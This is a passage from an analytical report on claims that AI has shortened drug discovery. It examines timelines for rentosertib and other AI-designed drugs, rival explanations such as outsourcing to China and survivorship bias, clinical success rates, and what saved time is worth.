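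The first molecules bound TNIK tightly, but they barely dissolved, liver enzymes destroyed them quickly, and they blocked enzymes that the body needs to process other drugs. Chemists removed these common faults in lead optimisation, much as in the invented asthma project. The chemists had a head start because other researchers had already published crystal structures of TNIK with two earlier inhibitors in the pocket.

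| Date | Event | Months from start |
|---|---|---|
| About late August 2019 | Search for a target begins | 0 |
| December 2020 | Insilico chooses the candidate | About 16 |
| 24 February 2021 | Insilico announces the candidate | About 18 |
| 22 November 2021 | First dose in people | About 27 |
| By 24 February 2022 | First trial with rising doses | About 30 |

The start date is an estimate based on two statements by Insilico. The company said it took just under 18 months to reach a candidate and under 30 months to reach the February 2022 trial. These figures are consistent if the 18 months ended with the candidate's public announcement. If they ended with its selection in December 2020, the trial would have begun after about 32 months, longer than Insilico stated.

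Insilico's 2021 and 2022 articles date the nomination to December 2020, but its *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* dates it to February 2021. The date of the first dose is the easiest part of the timeline to check. *A Single Microdose Study to Evaluate the Pharmacokinetics of INS018_055* (2021), an entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry (ANZCTR), records that all eight volunteers enrolled on 22 November 2021 and that data collection ended a day later. The study was submitted to an ethics committee on 24 August and approved on 1 October. Ethics submission to first dose took 90 days, while IFP estimates that ethics approval and hospital contracts take about six months in the US.

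In this first test, however, each volunteer received only a single injection of 100 micrograms, a hundredth of the lowest dose in the next trial, so that researchers could see how the body handles the drug. Regulators generally require less animal evidence before such a microdose. Insilico says it had already completed its IND-enabling studies by then, so the lighter requirements may not have saved it any time. If "entering the clinic" means starting a normal first trial, the figure is 30 months instead of 27.

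Either way, most of the time was saved before Insilico had a candidate. Rentosertib reached its microdose study 9 to 11 months after becoming a candidate, and its trial with rising doses after 12 to 14 months. Both are close to the 12 months in the 2010 model, so Insilico moved at about the normal pace in this stage, even though it ran the first studies in Australia and New Zealand rather than the US.

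Rentosertib's time to clinic was 55% to 59% shorter than the 66 months in that model. The opening of the Reuters story describes this kind of saving, and in this case it covers the whole route to the clinic. But this is a single project, and the size of the cut depends on the baseline. If conventional research takes 2.5 to 4 years to reach a candidate, as Insilico estimated in 2025, and another 12 months to reach the clinic, then 30 months is a cut of only 29% to 50%.

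Journalists have sometimes overstated how quickly the drug was developed. Fortune (2026) reported that Insilico got the drug to clinical trials in 18 months, compared with an average of four years at more traditional companies. In the paper by Ren and colleagues, the 18 months run from target discovery to the selection of the drug candidate. Fortune's figure leaves out at least nine months of manufacturing, safety studies and trial preparation.

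Nobody outside Insilico has confirmed when the project began, and most of the paper's authors worked for the company. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development from Empirical Screening*, a 2026 review, warns that the time and cost are self-reported. The warning is fair, because the review gives about $150,000 for the work up to the candidate, whereas Insilico gave about $2.6 million, 17 times as much. The lower figure may cover only part of the work.

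### Exscientia and Recursion

An earlier drug, DSP-1181, had already shown that a fast start does not guarantee success. In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, announced the drug's first human trial, for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They said the exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years, the same baseline that Insilico uses now. Sumitomo later dropped the drug because the trial results did not meet its criteria.

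Recursion, an American AI-first company, took over Exscientia in late 2024. Recursion reported that its own cancer drug, REC-1245, took less than 18 months to go from target identification to the start of IND-enabling studies. That is similar to the time Insilico reported for its slowest project, and the measured period also ends at about the point where a company has chosen its candidate.

### TD Cowen's 70%

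TD Cowen used a survey of industry insiders' opinions to judge where drug companies will spend money. Respondents put the cuts in preclinical time and cost at up to 70%. According to Axios, the survey also indicated that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years, and that purchases of technology and laboratory equipment could add $1 billion in spending.

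Paul and colleagues allowed 54 months to reach a candidate. A 70% cut would leave about 16, which is within Insilico's usual range. The same cut to the full 66 months to the clinic would leave about 20, but rentosertib took at least 27. Cutting only the 12 months after the candidate by 70% would leave less than four. The 70% figure is therefore plausible as a best case for the time to candidate, but much less so for either span that ends in the clinic.

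## How much of the saving is due to AI?

AI probably explains much of the fall in the number of molecules that companies have to make and test, but nobody has published the data needed to work out how many of the saved months are due to it. Chinese laboratories, which rely mostly on labour rather than AI, already work fast enough to produce as large a cut as Novartis reported. Chance and the choice of projects can also make a company look much faster when it hasn't changed.

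### The companies' explanation

The companies say their chemists use data and models to decide which molecules not to make. In the Reuters story that Ya Libnan republished, Fiona Marshall of Novartis said the company has had plenty of data and "now we can really use that data in a much more sophisticated way". Rejecting weak designs early saves time because each design-make-test cycle a team skips shortens the project by the weeks that cycle would have taken.

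Better predictions would also reduce the number of design cycles a team needs, which several of the rival explanations would not. Faster laboratories and shorter waits make each cycle quicker, but a team would still need about as many cycles and might even run more. *Beyond Efficiency* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy BCG, describes Chinese teams using cheap, skilled labour to get through more design and testing loops in the same time. The fall from eight cycles to three that Novo Nordisk reports is therefore more likely to come from better predictions than from faster laboratory work.

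If Novo Nordisk's cycles ran one after another, it saved 52 weeks. By a crude calculation, dropping five cycles accounts for 20 to 40 of those weeks, depending on whether the dropped cycles are counted at the new, shorter length or the old one. If AI gets credit for all the dropped cycles and none of the shortening, its share of the saving is 38% to 77%. The true share could be higher, since AI may have shortened the cycles too, or lower, if the newer projects were easier or the chemists made more molecules in each cycle.

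Matt Truppo of Sanofi expects the gains to come first in the diseases where his company has the most data of its own. That pattern would fit with the models causing the savings, but chemists' experience alone could also produce it, because a company's chemists usually have the most experience in those same diseases.

### Large cuts before today's AI

The average time from synthesis to clinic had already fallen by 40%, from 52.0 to 31.2 months, between the two groups of drugs that DiMasi and colleagues surveyed. The groups' midpoints are about twelve and a half years apart, so the time fell by roughly 4% a year. At that pace, a company would cut it by about a third in ten years without any of the tools in the Reuters story.

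The pace probably didn't last, since KMR Group saw no improvement in the years just before 2012. The surveys also leave out most of the work that Novartis and Novo Nordisk say they have sped up. Still, they show that ordinary improvement can make the industry much faster, and a company that compares itself with its own record from a decade ago should allow for some improvement of this kind.

Claims of large time savings also predate today's AI. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *How Drug Development Cycles May Be ‘Getting Smaller and Smaller’*, reported that preclinical trials used to take as long as 24 months and that some took as little as two or three by 2016. That cut of about 90% is larger than any in the November 2026 story, but it compares the slowest old projects with the fastest new ones, which would show a large cut in almost any year.

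### Parallel work and fewer reviews

McKinsey credits better organisation, including parallel work and simpler reviews, with cuts of over 40% in the time from candidate to clinic. Parallel work suits that stage because the team knows in advance which batches, animal studies and documents it will need. It helps less in lead optimisation, where chemists need the results of one test before they can choose the next design.

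A company can still save time by pursuing several families of molecules at once. Suppose a team has two families and needs nine months to test each. If the first fails and the second succeeds, the work takes 18 months in sequence and nine in parallel. Working in parallel requires twice as many chemists during those nine months, but no new software. The company would also make more molecules in that period, whereas Novartis says it made far fewer than usual in its Huntington's disease project. That counts against parallel work as the explanation for the time saved on that project, but not on the others in Novartis's average.

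Fewer or quicker reviews could account for a smaller part of the saving. Suppose a three-year project has four reviews and waits six weeks for each. Cutting each wait to two weeks would save 16 weeks, or about a tenth of the project. Novartis saved 12 to 18 months, so on these invented numbers, quicker reviews would account for between a fifth and a third of its saving.

### Faster laboratories, especially in China

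Outsourcing is a stronger rival explanation because its effect could be so large. Wu and colleagues estimate that getting from a hit to a drug candidate takes 50% to 70% as long in China as in the US. That is 30% to 50% less time, almost exactly the range of Novartis's reported cut. They also estimate that leading Chinese contract laboratories take 60% to 70% as long as their US and European competitors.

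AI seems to explain little of this. Wu and colleagues call the existing advantage "labor-driven" and say the industry is still in the early stages of using AI at scale. Their figures come from BCG's own survey and analysis, and compare countries rather than the same project done in two places. A Western company that sent its chemistry to China might save less time, especially if it kept its own slow reviews.

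Some Chinese companies claim to be faster still. According to Timmerman Report's *Report from China Setting Sight on New Modalities and Global Markets* (2025), they reach a candidate for RNA and other genetic medicines in nine months, perhaps three times as fast as is normal in the US. Nine months is also the record of Insilico, the AI-first company. The claim is plausible at least for siRNA drugs, which switch off a chosen gene, because the stages that Wu and colleagues list before the candidate add up to between 4 and 13 months. But the gene's own sequence largely determines the design of an siRNA drug, so chemists are unlikely to find a tablet drug that quickly.

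Working in China can also speed up the later stage. PitchBook's *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape* (2026) gives a common industry benchmark of 12 to 18 months saved by starting first human trials there. BioCentury's *China is redefining time-to-clinic, and it could be transformational* (2025) identifies faster first human data as the Chinese advantage most likely to change drug development permanently. Time saved in moving molecules "into the clinic" is therefore harder to credit to AI than time saved in reaching a candidate.

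Large drug companies want to use this advantage. Fangning Zhang, who leads McKinsey's life sciences work in Greater China, said in BioSpace's *With Chinese Assets in Hand* that buyers made some recent licensing deals partly because they believed the Chinese partner's speed could help them reach trials sooner.

Reuters didn't report where the seven companies did their laboratory work. Even if they did much of it in China, outsourcing would explain a saving only if they outsourced a larger share of the work than before. If a company already relied on Chinese laboratories in its earlier period, its baseline includes their speed.

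### Easier targets and a looser candidate

A project goes faster when other researchers have already studied the target, because they may have published its structure, a working assay and molecules to start from. Dogum writes in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that PsiThera, which designs drugs with AI and physics-based models, moved a project from identifying hits to lead optimisation in four months. Paul and colleagues allowed 18 months for turning hits into a lead. But PsiThera's target was TNFα, an inflammatory protein that companies have blocked with injected antibodies since the 1990s.

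The biology of TNFα is well known, but PsiThera wants an oral drug, and chemists have long struggled to block TNFα with a small molecule. So AI may well deserve much of the credit for those four months. The 18-month norm is still a poor comparison, because it covers targets of every kind.

A company can also lower its average just by taking on more known targets. Suppose projects with known targets take 24 months to reach a candidate and projects with new ones take 48. With half the projects of each kind, the average is 36 months. If nine in ten have known targets, it falls to 26.4 months, a cut of 27%, although no project has become faster. Under these assumptions, even switching entirely to known targets would lower Novartis's old average only to 24 months, not to 18.

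What is known about Novartis's projects doesn't suggest that the company has switched to easy targets. It used AI to look for new targets in kidney disease, and its Huntington's project needed an unusual kind of molecule that could enter the brain. However, Marshall's average may not include either project.

A looser definition of a candidate is easier to detect. If a company chose its candidates sooner by postponing some checks, the time from candidate to clinic would get longer, and more candidates might fail in the IND-enabling studies. Publishing the time taken before and after candidate selection, along with the failure rate, would show whether this had happened.

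The endpoint of a timeline can also change when others report it. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Recursion had needed 18 months to move a cancer molecule into clinical testing, against an industry average of 42. Recursion has given almost the same figure for REC-1245, but only up to the start of IND-enabling studies. If both figures describe that drug, the Reuters figure leaves out the time those studies took. The 42-month average matches the time Paul and colleagues allowed for getting from hits to a candidate, so it may also end before clinical testing.

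### Finished projects are the fast ones

The average timeline for recent projects is too short because it leaves out slow projects that are still running. The more recent the projects, the larger the error.

Suppose a company never gets any faster. Its projects take anywhere from 18 to 54 months to reach a candidate, spread evenly, with an average of 36. In November 2026 it calculates the average for the projects that have finished:

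| Projects started in | Longest possible time so far | Share finished | Average of finished projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 58 months | 100% | 36 months |
| January 2023 | 46 months | 78% | 32 months |
| January 2024 | 34 months | 44% | 26 months |
| January 2025 | 22 months | 11% | 20 months |

The average seems to fall by 44% in three years, well within the range Novartis reported, although Novartis may not have calculated its average this way.

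Grouping projects by the date they finish removes most of this effect, but not if the company is growing. Suppose half its projects take 20 months and half take 40, and at the beginning of 2025 it doubled the number it starts each month. The fast projects finishing in November 2026 began in March 2025, after the doubling, and the slow ones began in July 2023, before it. Twice as many fast projects as slow ones therefore finish that month, and the average across all of them is about 27 months instead of 30.

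The better method is to follow every project from its start and measure how long it takes for half of them to produce a candidate. Medical researchers measure survival this way when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. In the table, only 44% of the January 2024 projects have finished after 34 months, so the company would know that the halfway point is beyond 34 months and would not mistake 26 months for the typical time.

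### How many projects would show a real change?

Drug projects vary so much in length that a few slow ones can make an average jump. In the Tufts survey of 17 programmes, the time from first synthesis to first dose averaged 151 weeks with a standard deviation of 90. Suppose a company compares the same number of projects, *n*, before and after it adopted AI. By the usual 95% standard, the difference between the two averages stands out from chance only if it exceeds:

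**1.96 × 90 × √(2/*n*) weeks**

| Projects in each period | Smallest difference that stands out | Share of the 151-week average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 weeks | 52% |
| 50 | 35 weeks | 23% |
| 100 | 25 weeks | 16% |

Halving 151 weeks saves about 76 weeks, just short of the difference needed for a clear result with ten projects in each period. A company that really had halved its timeline would therefore get a clear result in slightly less than half of such comparisons. With 50 projects in each period, it would almost certainly detect the change.

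The calculation assumes that the projects are independent, that their lengths vary equally in both periods, and that the averages follow a bell curve. Its spread comes from seven small and mid-sized companies. If halving the average also halved the spread in the later period, the threshold for ten projects would drop to about 62 weeks, and a halving would meet it. Large companies' projects may also be more uniform, and their time to candidate could vary less than this longer period, but none of the seven has published its spread.

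Chance can produce a large apparent saving when only the best of several results is reported. Suppose seven companies each compare ten old projects with ten new ones, and nothing has changed at any of them. On average, the luckiest company would still seem to have saved about 54 weeks, or 36%. A claim of "as much as half" also reports the best result from a group, so it needs more evidence than an average for all seven would.

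### Critics and defenders

The best-known critics mostly accept that AI has made early research faster. Santoro (2026), writing in ProMarket, agrees that AI has transformed the search for molecules, but argues that the search was never the costly or failure-prone part of making a medicine. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" but also finds that AI has become good at identifying drug candidates.

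In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz says AI works best when there are plenty of relevant observations, a goal precise enough to optimise, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Much of lead optimisation meets these conditions, since a chemist can measure a molecule's solubility within days. Choosing a target doesn't, because researchers may wait years for a trial to show whether they chose correctly. If Shaywitz is correct, AI should save the most time in the design-make-test cycles, which is where Novo Nordisk says it did.

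Critics and companies disagree more sharply about the data. Primack and Rychlewski report that Derek Lowe, who writes about drug discovery, doubts that anyone knows how to clean up and sort the industry's messy cell data for AI, or even whether it is possible. Marshall says that Novartis can now put its data to good use. Both may be right, because measurements of how molecules dissolve or bind are much easier to compare than experiments on living cells.

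The timing of the companies' statements gives some reason for doubt. *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (Fick and Erman, 2026) reported that in January 2026 industry executives were still saying AI had yet to deliver on finding new molecules that lead to major medical advances. A Novartis project that reached its candidate in November after 18 to 24 months had already been running for 8 to 14 months in January. If AI was making such projects much faster, some evidence should already have been visible inside the company.

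Finding a molecule sooner is easier than finding one that leads to a major advance. Executives and scientists at an April panel in Boston said AI was cutting timelines but had not yet changed how researchers discover new medicines, according to New India Abroad's *AI reshapes drug R&D, but limits remain*.

Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive and an Anthropic board member, says new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. That is a forecast for the whole process, so it doesn't help explain the months that companies say they have already saved.

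### What a fair test would look like

Published estimates of how much time AI saves vary widely and rarely come from controlled comparisons. In *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of work published up to February 2026, Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026) report time reductions of about 30–70% for finding targets and hits, and 50–80% for early discovery. They caution readers to treat such figures as industry-reported or modelled estimates.

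A fair test would cover every project a company starts, including those it later drops. The company would define its milestones in advance and record the dates on which it chose the target, made the first compound, chose the candidate and gave the first dose. The test would then compare projects with similar targets and the same type of drug. It would also record how many molecules each team made, how many chemists it had and which laboratories did the work, to help separate the effect of AI from the other explanations.

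Most importantly, the test needs a comparison group of teams working in the same years without the AI tools. Suppose teams with the tools cut their time to candidate from 36 months to 22, while teams without them went from 36 to 30. The six months saved by the second group would reflect faster contractors, fewer reviews and everything else that changed for both groups. AI would account for the other eight of the 14 months saved by the first group.

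The most convincing design would assign the AI tools to teams at random, but few companies would withhold useful tools from half their chemists for three years. They could instead introduce the tools at their sites one after another, in random order, and compare each site with those still waiting. Chemists would still share ideas between sites, so this comparison would underestimate the effect of AI.

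The industry already has much of what it needs for a simpler version. All seven companies in the Reuters story have contributed data to the Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum, which tracks how long discovery takes, among other measures. If each company also recorded which projects used AI and for what, the Forum's analysts could compare projects across companies without revealing any company's figures to its rivals.

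## Will medicines reach patients sooner?

A medicine that succeeds should reach patients sooner. If the later stages take as long as before, Novartis's reported saving would bring approval forward by 12 to 18 months in a process that lasts more than 13 years. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, and there is little evidence so far that AI has improved those odds beyond the first phase.

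### How much of the whole process gets shorter

In their 2010 model, Paul and colleagues allowed 162 months, or 13.5 years, from choosing a target to launching the drug. The first dose in people comes after 66 months.

| What gets shorter | Months saved | Share of 162 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time to candidate, by Novartis's reported saving | 12–18 | 7–11% |
| Time to candidate, by half | 27 | 17% |
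| Time to clinic, by half | 33 | 20% |
| Time from first dose to launch, by half | 48 | 30% |

Even if a company halved its whole time to clinic, as the opening of the Reuters story suggests, four-fifths of the process would remain.

Most of the remainder is human trials, which run in three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients, according to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

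The model's 96 months for this part agree closely with measured data. DiMasi and colleagues found an average of 96.8 months from the first human test to approval. The stages match too. The model has 18, 30, 30 and 18 months for the three phases and the regulator's review, and the survey found 19.8, 30.3, 30.7 and 16.0. (The survey figures for the phases run from the start of one to the start of the next, since companies often begin a phase before the previous one has ended.)

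Later drugs took about as long. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, examined 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 and found a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, with little change over the decade. ITIF, a technology think tank, gives an average of 10.5 years in *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). An average would normally be higher than a median here because some drugs take more than 20 years.

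The fastest drug in the sample, the lung cancer treatment osimertinib, took 984 days. It had accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug on an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, before that benefit is confirmed. Brown and colleagues found that drugs with this status spent about three years less in development, twice Novartis's larger saving. The FDA reserves accelerated approval for serious diseases, so most drugs can't get it.

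Time saved before human testing can also be lost later. Between the two groups of drugs that DiMasi and colleagues surveyed, the time from synthesis to first human test fell by 20.8 months, but the time from first human test to approval rose by 6.5 months. The total time from synthesis to approval therefore fell by only about 14 months, or 10%.

Something similar may be happening now. *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from the IQVIA Institute, part of a health-data company, found that clinical development took longer in 2025 and that the gaps between trials grew by three months. That increase is between a sixth and a quarter of the time Novartis says it saves.

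David Siderovski, a pharmacologist quoted in Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), said drug development has intentional bottlenecks to make sure drugs are safe and effective. A trial that has to follow patients for a year takes at least a year, however quickly a company found the drug.

### Why failure matters more than speed

DiMasi and colleagues estimated that only 11.8% of drugs that enter human trials win approval. Of every 100 that start Phase I, about 60 go on to Phase II and 21 reach Phase III. Phase II is the hardest to pass, with only about 35% moving on.

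Suppose a company starts trials of ten drugs a year. At these rates, about 12 of the 100 drugs it starts testing each decade will become new medicines. If it halves its discovery time but still starts ten trials a year, it gets the same 12, only earlier. If it instead raises its Phase II success rate from 35% to 50%, it gets about 17.

The industry has shortened early development before without raising its success rate. The rate nearly halved from 21.5% in the team's previous survey, while the time from synthesis to clinic fell by 40% over the same period. Companies may have taken on harder diseases, and nothing suggests that the faster start caused the failures.

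### Do AI-designed drugs fail less often?

AI-designed drugs seem to pass Phase I more often than other drugs and Phase II about as often. The best-known figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues at BCG, who in 2024 reported success rates of 80–90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives historical rates of 40–65% for Phase I and about 40% for Phase II. It also reports that Jayatunga and colleagues counted 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023.

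The data firm PitchBook compares the 40% success rate with an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, but notes that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If all ten were in Phase II, 40% means four successes. Even if the true success rate were 29%, ten trials would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

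*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, points out three problems with the Phase I figure: the sample is small, companies use "AI-discovered" loosely, and much of the data comes from the companies themselves.

A more careful comparison found a smaller advantage. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes an analysis of small companies that included only programmes with verified use of AI. Over the latest three years, 75% of these programmes passed Phase I, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. They passed Phase II at about the same rate as the other drugs, and too few had finished Phase III to analyse.

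Roland argues that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, which hasn't happened. If this holds up, it is a real gain. Raising Phase I success alone from 60% to 75% would lift the overall success rate in DiMasi and colleagues' data from 11.8% to about 15%. But the sample is again small, and industry-wide success rates didn't change.

A stronger effect in Phase I would fit David Shaywitz's view that AI works best where feedback is fast and plentiful. Phase I depends mostly on the molecule's own properties, whereas in Phase II even a good molecule fails if the target is wrong. But Bender and colleagues, whom the cancer review cites, give AI less credit. They argue that most AI-derived programmes involve familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

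Individual drugs have had mixed results. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 was safe in a trial of 91 adults but missed its goals for itch and inflammation, according to IntuitionLabs. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug failed to get beyond an early trial.

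Rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, has the most encouraging result. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3. Each of the four groups was small, so the plausible range for that gain was wide, from 11 to 186 millilitres. Only 67% of the high-dose group completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo.

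### From 117 candidates to 129

If AI is speeding up discovery, more AI-enabled drugs should eventually reach trials. In March 2026 researchers counted 129 such drugs at 69 companies, up from about 117 eight months earlier, according to the Reuters story that Ya Libnan republished. That is a 10% increase, at a rate of about 18 drugs a year.

The earlier number comes from *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, Haque and Sai-Palm's summary for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs, it covers 117 drugs at 63 companies, and 60 of the drugs had completed Phase I but only eight had completed Phase II.

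The date of that first count is uncertain. IntuitionLabs dates it to 1 December 2025. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), a small tracking site, dates it to July 2025, which fits the eight months in the Reuters story. If December is right, the 12 extra drugs appeared in three or four months, and the yearly pace would be at least twice as high.

Either way, the count provides little evidence about the time savings companies reported in November. A drug in trials by March 2026 had usually become a candidate at least a year earlier, and discovery work on it began earlier still. A project Novartis sped up in 2025 and 2026 would not appear in such a count until 2027 or later.

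Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who helped compile the data, expects a sharp rise over the next one to three years. But he doesn't know whether the drugs will succeed more often. "I don't think they're going to be approved any quicker", he told Reuters, because human trials and regulators remain bottlenecks.

Haque is probably right about the time from first dose to approval, which has barely changed in decades. But if a drug enters trials a year earlier and that time stays the same, patients still get it a year earlier.

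### Has any AI-designed drug won approval?

By 25 November 2026, neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency had approved an AI-discovered drug, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. China has approved one that researchers found with AI's help. These are the drugs that have got furthest:

| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| WLU6937 | Covid-19 | Helped screen compounds | Conditional approval in China |
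| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Machine learning, alongside physics-based simulation | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Helped engineer the antibody | Phase III |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase III |

Westlake University announced the approval of WLU6937 on 2 September, according to China's Science and Technology Daily (2026). Its researchers chose a well-known viral enzyme as the target and used AI to pick more than 100 promising compounds from a library of 49 billion. Another round of AI predictions cut these to nine within days, and six of them strongly blocked the virus. The newspaper still says that no drug designed entirely by AI has been approved anywhere, which is fair because WLU6937 came from an existing library.

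The team chose its candidate six months into the project and finished its trials at three and a half years. That is exceptionally fast, but AI can explain only part of it. If choosing the candidate had taken a year and a half, the total would have been four and a half years, still far below the norm. Covid trials can be short because most patients recover quickly, and Brown and colleagues found that antivirals generally take less time to develop than other drugs.

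Takeda's zasocitinib could become the first AI drug approved in the US. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, relied partly on simulating the physics of molecules. That modelling dates from around 2016, about 11 years before the expected decision.

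The first patient in rentosertib's Phase III trial received a dose in September 2026. Insilico plans to enrol about 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks, so the trial can't finish before September 2027. It will probably finish considerably later, because recruiting the patients will take time.

### What a saved year is worth

The best argument for speed is that it lets a company try more ideas. A team that needs 21 months per candidate instead of 36 can produce about 17 candidates in the time it once needed for ten. If 69% of the seven extra candidates reach the clinic, as in the model by Paul and colleagues, the company has about five more drugs to test. Testing them costs about $550 million, based on DiMasi and colleagues' average of $114 million per drug that enters trials, and yields a little over half a new medicine on average. Faster discovery can therefore produce more medicines,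 but only if the company also pays for more trials.

Faster research also saves money, because investors could have earned a return elsewhere on what a company spends. DiMasi and colleagues put that lost return at 10.5% a year above inflation. They estimated that each approved drug costs $1.4 billion in spending, including spending on drugs that failed, and almost $1.2 billion more in lost returns.

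A year saved in trials reduces this cost more than a year saved before them, because money spent earlier is also tied up for less time. If companies spend evenly within each period, cutting a year from the work before human trials would save about $50 million per approved drug, while cutting a year from the trials would save about $175 million. The year Sanofi saved in lunsekimig's clinical trials could therefore be worth more than a similar saving in discovery.

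Patents also make time saved later more valuable to companies. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file once they have made the molecule. A year saved after filing therefore adds a year of protected sales, while a year saved on earlier design-make-test cycles brings those sales forward without lengthening the protected period.

Brown and colleagues estimate that saving a day is worth nearly $1 million. They base this on the price of FDA vouchers that shorten a drug's review by about 120 days, which companies have bought for $100 million or more. But a company uses a voucher when its drug is close to approval. A new candidate has only about an 8% chance of being approved, and its sales are roughly nine years away. After adjusting for those odds and discounting the sales at the same 10.5% rate, a day saved in discovery is worth about $33,000, or $12 million for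 a year.

Reaching patients first also matters less if a better drug follows. Bristol Myers Squibb launched Sotyktu in 2022, but its sales were only $291 million in 2025. Zasocitinib, a later drug from Takeda, acts on the same target. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, against 14% for Sotyktu. Some analysts think zasocitinib could eventually sell $5 billion a year if regulators also approve it for other diseases.
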